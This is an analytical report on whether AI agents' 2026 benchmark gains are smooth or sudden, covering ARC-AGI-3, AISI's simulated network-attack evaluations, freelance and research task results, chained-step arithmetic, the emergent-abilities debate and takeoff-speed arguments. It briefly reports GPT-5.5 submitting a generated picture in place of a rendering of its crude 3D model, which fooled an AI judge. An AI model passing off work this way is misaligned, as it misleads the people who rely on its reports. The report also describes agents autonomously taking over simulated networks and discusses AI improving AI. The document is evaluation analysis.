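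OpenAI's chart shows its models' ARC-AGI-3 scores rising from 7.8% to 99.9% in one generation, but the company ran GPT-6 Astra in its own scaffold with two settings changed. OpenAI says the changes bring the test closer to real use and do not specifically target the benchmark. According to a blog post by the software company MindStudio, the adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as products like ChatGPT normally do. MindStudio considers this a fair way to test a model but not to compare it with older ones, which ran under less favourable conditions.

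The ARC Prize Foundation verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. If the setup made about as much difference for GPT-6 Astra, that model would have scored around 70% in the standard setup.

The rise from Opus 5's 30% to GPT-6 Astra's 70% in six weeks still looks like a jump, but a percentage scale makes progress look fastest in the middle. On the logistic scale that Epoch uses for its index, the rise from under 1% in March to 30.2% in July is at least 3.8 units, or 0.9 a month. At that pace, the further 1.7 units from 30.2% to 70% would take about 1.8 months. GPT-6 Astra arrived after about 1.4 months, so it would have been roughly two weeks ahead of trend. By November the frontier had reached 79%, the score that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 49 percentage points since July but only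 2.2 units, so progress slowed a little.

This calculation shows that the scores are compatible with smooth progress, but it can't show that progress was smooth, because it uses very few scores and assumes that the logistic curve suits the test. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize instead called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change", partly because it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team limited this judgement to interactive reasoning and did not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

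### Working across several systems

AISI tests longer tasks on simulated company networks, where an agent must combine many skills across many machines. It divides the attack on one network, "The Last Ones", into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all. AISI gave each model ten attempts in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and a later post.

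| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The step counts show that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through this work on average before Mythos Preview went six steps further. Full completions alone make it look as if agents were incapable of the work until April 2026 and then suddenly capable.

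Average step counts can also obscure large differences between attempts. Mythos Preview's three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, little more than Opus 4.6 typically managed, so most of the improvement came from the completed attempts. Once a model gets past whatever stops the others in the middle of the network, the rest may be comparatively easy, though ten attempts are too few to be confident of that.

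AISI saw a smaller jump in tests of single skills. In its capture-the-flag challenges, an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. AISI called this continued improvement and used "significant improvement" only for the network tests. Small gains at each step compound over a longer task, so the two results may reflect much the same advance.

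The later checkpoint completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the early one in three, which is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence comes from a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. The early checkpoint never completed it, and the later one did so in three of ten attempts. Both checkpoints belonged to the same announced model, and AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

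In December 2026, AISI reported tests on its hardest network yet, which had better protection and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The conditions favoured the agents, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start.

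The change from no takeovers by GPT-5.6 Sol to a perfect record by GPT-6 Astra overstates how suddenly cyber skills improved. In OpenAI's tests of single skills, GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success, and GPT-6 Astra improved on it a lot, by amounts that differed from skill to skill. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, the share of tasks solved rose from 55.9% to 88.0%. On ExploitGym, which covers known software weaknesses, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. The largest relative gain was on weaknesses from the previous three months, where success rose from 5.5% to 39.0%.

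### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and jewellery designs. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects that agents passed.

| Model | Release | Projects at professional standard |
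|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |

The share rose sixfold in six months and nearly doubled in the twelve days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But the Center for AI Safety ran the three newest models in stronger scaffolds, in which a second agent criticizes each piece of work and sends it back for revision. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project instead of $50, because that model costs more per token. Fable 5 was clearly the best of the five models, but some of the rise since February is due to better scaffolds.

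The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have produced a false jump. It adjusted the judge until the judge agreed with people about four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects on average. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The human scores were about two to two and a half times the earlier average, while the judge's were more than five times that average. One reason for the difference is that the judge couldn't use professional software well enough to find the flaws. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model, and only someone who opened the model would notice.

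Freelance work doesn't fit METR's time horizons. Agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A doubling time for coding tasks therefore can't simply be applied to freelance work in general.

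Anthropic's newer models also improved unevenly. Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index over Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, while other tests showed almost no gain. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge rates the finished work. One of them, AA-Briefcase, consists of 91 office projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the individual requirements than any other model tested at the time, but met all of them on only 3% of the projects. As with the simulated networks, partial scores show progress long before complete successes become common.

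### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on real work because its researchers give agents many of their own tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

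OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

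METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how fast this is. A success rate of 23% means odds of about 0.30, and 46% means odds of 0.85, 2.9 times as high. If the curve has a slope of 1, the time horizon rises in proportion to the odds, so it grew 2.9-fold in seven months, or doubled every 4.6 months. That is not much slower than on METR's tests. With a flatter curve, the growth would be faster. The estimate assumes that researchers delegated the same kind of work in both months. They probably gave the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more, in which case the agents improved more than the success rates show.

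### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

Ramez Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same OpenAI data. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to estimate a time horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% reliability, for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents inside the two companies reliably handled tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's internal figure with the benchmark scores of its own models instead of the industry's best. Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work.

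Naam lists three objections from critics, including that Epoch's index may be the wrong starting point. This is a reasonable worry about the exact ratios, since any error in converting index scores to hours would change them. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain some of the gap between 33 and 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own scores.

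The third objection is that some tasks in a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. Such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 1, which gives it an 80% horizon of two and a half hours. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to about 38 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

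METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently, which could account for even more of the 33-fold gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and these people can take ten times as long as someone who knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a task it estimates at two hours might take one of METR's testers a day or more. Together with the impossible tasks, this could explain most of the gap. Naam would still be right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand to an agent at work.

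Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more to the question of jumps than the size of the gap. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon fell further behind the extrapolations from June to October, yet its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. These can both be true if agents got better at long tasks but kept making occasional mistakes on short ones, which would raise the 50% horizon while holding down the 80% one. On this reading, the range of real work agents could do grew at close to the benchmark pace, but their reliability improved more slowly.

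### Work that requires judgement

Trends are hardest to establish for work that no program can check. In June, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

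METR has added tests of judgement to its evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) included conceptual arguments that people had already rated. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues collects results on such work. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

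Agents improved at this task, even though the number of useful designs stayed at zero. METR's staff graded the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for the staff to use it. Nobody can convert the improvement into months.

Epoch AI's test of ordinary office work has the same limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is good evidence that a record benchmark score doesn't make an agent a satisfactory employee, but one round of tests can't show how quickly agents are improving. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*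 had earlier proposed repeating such tests regularly on the same tasks, which would eventually produce a trend. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

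## Why can steady improvement look sudden on long tasks?

Unlike AISI's step counts on its simulated networks, many tests of agents give no partial credit. An agent passes a long task only if it gets every essential step right, so a small, steady improvement on each step can sharply increase the number of tasks it passes.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, so that success or failure on one doesn't affect the others, then:

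chance of success = pⁿ

The table applies this to a 32-step task, the length of AISI's first network attack. The last column gives the task length that the same agent would complete half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 32 steps | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 85% | 138 steps |

The 50% length is the number of steps n at which pⁿ, the agent's chance of completing every step, equals 0.5, so n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% gains half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 138.

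This can explain only a limited amount of suddenness. Halving the error rate raises the success rate on a long task to about its square root, for example from 4% to 20%, from 25% to 50%, or from 81% to 90%. The gain is never more than about 25 percentage points. To go from 10% to 90%, an agent has to halve its error rate about four and a half times, whether the task has 30 steps or 3,000. The rise just comes later for the longer task. If the task length at which agents succeed half the time doubles every four months, the rise takes about 18 months. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while its predecessor never had, so either the error rate fell by much more than half in one generation or the steps were not independent.

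### Very long sums

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. They also tested long chains directly, on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, and adds that number to a running total.

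All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but larger models went more turns before making a mistake. When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

Reasoning models did far better. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, the models would make one mistake in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. All three would then be more than 99.8% accurate on a single step and would score almost the same on a short test, even though GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's.

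### Ord's half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

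chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, though mixing the results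 of strong and weak workers could produce the same pattern.

The half-life model implies that agents become highly reliable at a task long after they first succeed at it. Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings of the half-life. Ord estimated that this would take about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. If they doubled every four months, it would take about two years.

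In January 2026, Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to rise or fall as a task goes on. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if it falls. The strongest AI models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model's value was below 1.

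The corrected curve makes high reliability even harder to predict. The Weibull and METR's logistic curve were each the better fit for seven of the 14 AI models, and they agree closely in the middle of the range. But Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR's data are therefore little help in predicting when agents will be dependable enough for work that tolerates one failure in a hundred.

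### When steps are not independent

A falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that an agent's risk of failure drops as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of human work, and the other half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent then passes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would pass only 36% of the two-hour tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall in the second hour, even though it stays constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no logistic or Weibull curve fitted to tasks of different lengths can rule out even a risk that rises during a task.

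Zhao then tested directly whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous answer. Every problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a gap of 31.5 percentage points between versions of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the difference. Because p fell in longer chains, both models did worse on them than the formula pⁿ predicts from short ones.

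A model's own mistakes can lower p further. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Large models that didn't write out their reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a clean record and got steadily worse as mistakes were added. Making the models larger didn't solve this. But reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also examined records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like cases of earlier mistakes leading to later ones, although they judged this by hand.

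An agent can complete many more long tasks if it learns to correct its mistakes. One that gets 95% of steps right and never notices its mistakes completes 19% of 32-step tasks. If it learns to catch and repair four-fifths of them, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 72%. A test that scored only first attempts at single steps would show no improvement. But checking doesn't always work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals, one family of models did better at first but then ran out of context (the text a model can take in at once), and another barely improved.

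Agents also tend to pass or fail the same tasks every time, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. This makes progress on any single task more abrupt, though the average over many tasks can still rise smoothly. In the extreme case, an agent with a 52% success rate always passes 52% of its tasks and always fails the rest, and each new model always passes a few more. Real agents are somewhere between this extreme and full independence. A test with only one simulated network should therefore show sharper jumps than METR's suite of 228 tasks, even if the underlying progress is the same.

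### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about language models before agents became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and versions of Google's LaMDA did until they reached 68 billion.

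Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered in 2023 that the sharpness came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a marker accepts only a completely correct answer, a five-digit sum is a chain of five steps:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

Accuracy on individual digits rises by 20 points each time, but accuracy on whole answers seems to take off near the end. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on addition problems, larger models got steadily more of the digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage of a sudden jump exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

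Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look like emergence, and they found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. However, they also saw sudden gains on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer that could be partly wrong.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.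 On the exam questions, the threshold also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. But once the loss was below 2.2, scores climbed gradually rather than leaping to a high level.

Whether improvement looks smooth or sudden can also depend on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and this split also appeared on a continuous measure of performance. As the models got larger, the proportion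 that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size could have seen either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of five sizes, with ten random seeds each, through training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model gave the right answer almost no probability for a long time, then that probability rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing varied from seed to seed, though larger models usually learned earlier. The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns into the previous checkpoint, it gained most of the ability, which suggests that the patterns were what it had been missing.

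These experiments show that a model can acquire an ability suddenly, but a score that averages hundreds of small abilities can still rise smoothly if they appear at different times. In the same way, METR's overall results can improve steadily while single tasks change from failure to success. A jump in the average would require many abilities to appear at once, or the appearance of one that many tasks depend on. The evidence also comes from small models. The largest in the study by Baherwani and colleagues had 410 million parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

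*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, warns that abrupt changes of this kind make it hard to predict whether and when a model will acquire a hazardous ability. That worry is well founded for narrow skills, because a smooth average does little to help predict them. A developer usually trains only one flagship model at a time, so it can't see how differently the model would have turned out with another random seed.

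### Crashing waves or a rising tide?

Researchers at MIT FutureTech asked whether workers should expect AI to improve suddenly or gradually. Their April 2026 announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, calls sudden gains "crashing waves". In a wave, AI goes from almost never succeeding at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years, and workers get little warning. In a "rising tide", AI improves gradually on many tasks at once.

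The study distinguishes the two by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the fall is steep, then at any given time AI can do nearly all tasks below a certain length and almost none above it, so each improvement greatly raises success on the few tasks near that length. If the fall is gradual, each improvement raises success a little on tasks of all lengths.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew 6,648 tasks from a US Labor Department database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could accept the work without edits.

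The models met that standard 60% of the time. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope four times as steep on METR's data, which would reduce success from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on short and long tasks improved at a similar pace.

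The researchers also estimated that the length of task AI could do at a fixed success rate was doubling every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tests. Success rates fall only gently as tasks get longer, so each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the success rate on any given task, even though such fast doubling looks like a sudden jump. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. If that trend continues, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030, though they consider this a fast scenario because progress may slow.

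This is strong evidence for gradual gains in self-contained written work, but much weaker evidence about agents. Each example was about 150 words long and included all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They didn't open files, use software or take a long series of actions in which an early mistake could spoil the rest. The researchers argue that the slope gets steeper when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. METR's much steeper results come mostly from computing, but in this study the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was close to the average. The difference between the two sets of results therefore probably has more to do with the kind of task than with the field.

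Inaccurate estimates of task length could also have flattened the slope, since the study relied on workers' reports of how long each task takes. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR, which they consider implausible. The newest models in the study came out in August 2025, so it can't show whether 2026 models brought a wave.

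### When a jump in usefulness is real

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a pass-or-fail score can exaggerate a change in ability. But such a score often measures what employers care about, because a nearly correct piece of work may be worth little until someone finds the mistake.

Suppose a 32-step job takes an employee four hours by hand. Checking an agent's version takes one hour, and if the agent made a mistake, the employee does the whole job by hand. On average, the agent saves four hours multiplied by its success rate, minus the hour spent checking.

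| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole job | Average time saved per job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | −52 minutes |
| 95% | 19% | −14 minutes |
| 98% | 52% | 66 minutes |
| 99% | 72% | 114 minutes |

A sensible employer would give every job to the agent that is 98% accurate and none to the one that is 95% accurate. A rise of only three percentage points in accuracy therefore produces a real jump in use and a real saving of more than an hour per job.

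When an agent becomes worth using depends on how long it takes to check its work. If checking took six minutes instead of an hour, the agent would start to save time at a success rate of 2.5%, so even the 90% accurate agent would be barely worth using. If checking took two hours, the agent would have to succeed half the time. Two employers with the same agent could therefore see its usefulness jump at times a year or more apart.

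When an agent can easily retry, the switch from failure to success also comes earlier. An attacker with a 3% success rate per attempt who can try 20 times without being caught has about a 46% chance of breaking in at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the agent gets stuck at the same step every time, retrying doesn't help, and the first model that can get past that step makes a sudden difference.

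A model doesn't have to be ahead of trend to produce any of these jumps in usefulness. In the 32-step example, an employer who counts only finished jobs would see two useless agents followed by a useful one. By also recording how often each step goes wrong, the employer could estimate in advance when agents will start to save time.

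## What could cause a real jump?

To be ahead of trend, and not just newly useful, an agent needs an unusual improvement in how its developer trained or runs it. Long before language models could act as agents, researchers were arguing about how often to expect such improvements.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that progress would probably be gradual, because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. When many well-funded teams work on the same problem, they try every improvement they can afford, so they are unlikely to overlook a cheap change worth years of progress. He expected large jumps mainly on problems that few people had worked on. For agents, this means clumsy but useful ones come first, and their earnings pay for better ones. Christiano expected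 the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that investment will keep AI progress gradual. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans do science. A modest change in an AI's design might make a similarly large difference to its abilities.

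Yudkowsky also compares AI that improves AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As physicists added layers of uranium and graphite, little happened while each neutron produced on average less than one new neutron. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. On this view, weak agents may change the economy very little before powerful ones appear, partly because laws can keep AI out of many industries but don't stop it from doing research in a laboratory.

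Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so a sudden gain in that ability shows little about abilities that companies spend billions to improve. His answer is good for skills that developers measure and train, but weaker for skills that appear as a by-product.

Much of the disagreement is about whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few big ones. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants cut the training time 15-fold through 21 separate innovations, each of which made training about 14% faster on average. Even the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, built on a technique that translation researchers had already used for three years. The best recent candidate for a single big idea is the reasoning model, which may have brought a jump equal to up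 to nine months of progress.

Agents' progress so far fits Christiano's view better. But Yudkowsky's threshold is the point where AI does most of the work of improving AI, and smooth progress before that point can't show what happens after it.

### Which causes last?

A cause that can work only once produces a level shift. A change of slope requires gains that keep arriving faster than before.

| Cause | Usual effect | What limits it |
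|---|---|---|
| Much larger training run | Level shift | The next run has to be larger still |
| More reinforcement learning | Steeper slope for a few years | It comes to use most of the training compute |
| Larger token budget | Level shift | The cost of each task |
| Better scaffold or tools | Level shift | Older models can often use them too |
| Later checkpoint of the same model | Small level shift | Further training brings smaller gains |
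| AI that does AI research | Steeper slope, which may keep steepening | Compute for experiments, and ideas that get harder to find |

Many level shifts in a row can look like a steady trend. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, says developers first scaled up pre-training, then training on human feedback, then reasoning and thinking time. Each method brought large gains until its returns fell, and developers then moved on to another. A level shift stands out only if it is unusually large or little else is improving at the time.

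### A larger training run

Pre-training is the most predictable of these causes. A model's ability to predict text improves smoothly as developers train it with more computing power. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final performance on this measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Yet GPT-4 looked like a jump on Epoch's index. Even when performance improves smoothly with computing power, it can rise abruptly over time if a developer increases that power by a large factor all at once.

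A rough formula gives the size of such a jump:

months ahead of trend = 12 × log(extra compute factor) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, such as improved algorithms and data. Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year and software efficiency also improves fourfold. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year, and a model trained with five times as much compute as an on-trend model would be seven months ahead. If software efficiency improved 16-fold a year instead, effective compute would grow 64-fold, and the same model would be 4.6 months ahead.

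If the compute used in later training runs goes back to growing fourfold a year from the new level, the lead stays the same size, which makes it a level shift. The slope changes only if training compute keeps growing faster than before. Large runs may also be necessary just to keep up with the trend, since GPT-6 Astra stayed close to it despite OpenAI's record training run.

Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, which is possible only while other organisations hold a large share. Within a few years, the laboratories may hold so much that their growth depends on how quickly manufacturers can make chips. Agents' abilities would then advance more slowly unless software improved faster.

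### Was Mythos Preview simply bigger?

Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend line, and an obvious explanation is its size. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but Todd infers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was about five times as large, because its price was about five times as high.

If it also used about five times as much training compute as an on-trend model, the formula gives a lead of roughly five to seven months, close to the measured lead. The results for two other models are consistent with this explanation. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released at almost the same time, was within a month of the old trend, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, showed no second jump.

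But price is poor evidence of a model's size, especially when the model is scarce and only selected partners can buy it. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data. If Anthropic had increased the data fivefold as well, Mythos Preview would have used 25 times the compute, and the predicted lead would double to between 9 and 14 months.

After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor dprkay (2026) suggests two ways to reconcile this with a jump at Mythos Preview. METR may have meant only that compute growth didn't cause the steeper slope, which would not rule out a one-off jump. Or Mythos Preview may have used an ordinary amount of compute for its date, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used unusually little. In that case, better methods would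 have lifted Mythos Preview above the trend, and Opus 4.7 would have stayed on it because Anthropic trained it with less compute.

The public evidence therefore makes size a plausible main cause of the April step but doesn't establish it. Size explains the later releases less well. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining models, mostly Opus, improved by 34.8 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The smaller models may have been catching up through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. A jump in a company's largest model would then show up as a temporarily faster rise in its smaller ones. But Opus 5.5 has already come close to the Mythos line, so dprkay considers this only a partial explanation.

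### Reinforcement learning on agent tasks

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent skills that text from the internet rarely demonstrates, such as recovering from a failed command. It can also make agents' abilities improve faster while its share of training compute is growing.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. A developer could increase reinforcement learning compute 40-fold a year, which would raise its share to 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute, fourfold a year. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, used this reasoning in early 2026. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, though dprkay suspects that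 reinforcement learning's share of compute is already too large to double again.

80,000 Hours reports Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning of this kind may use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which step was wrong.

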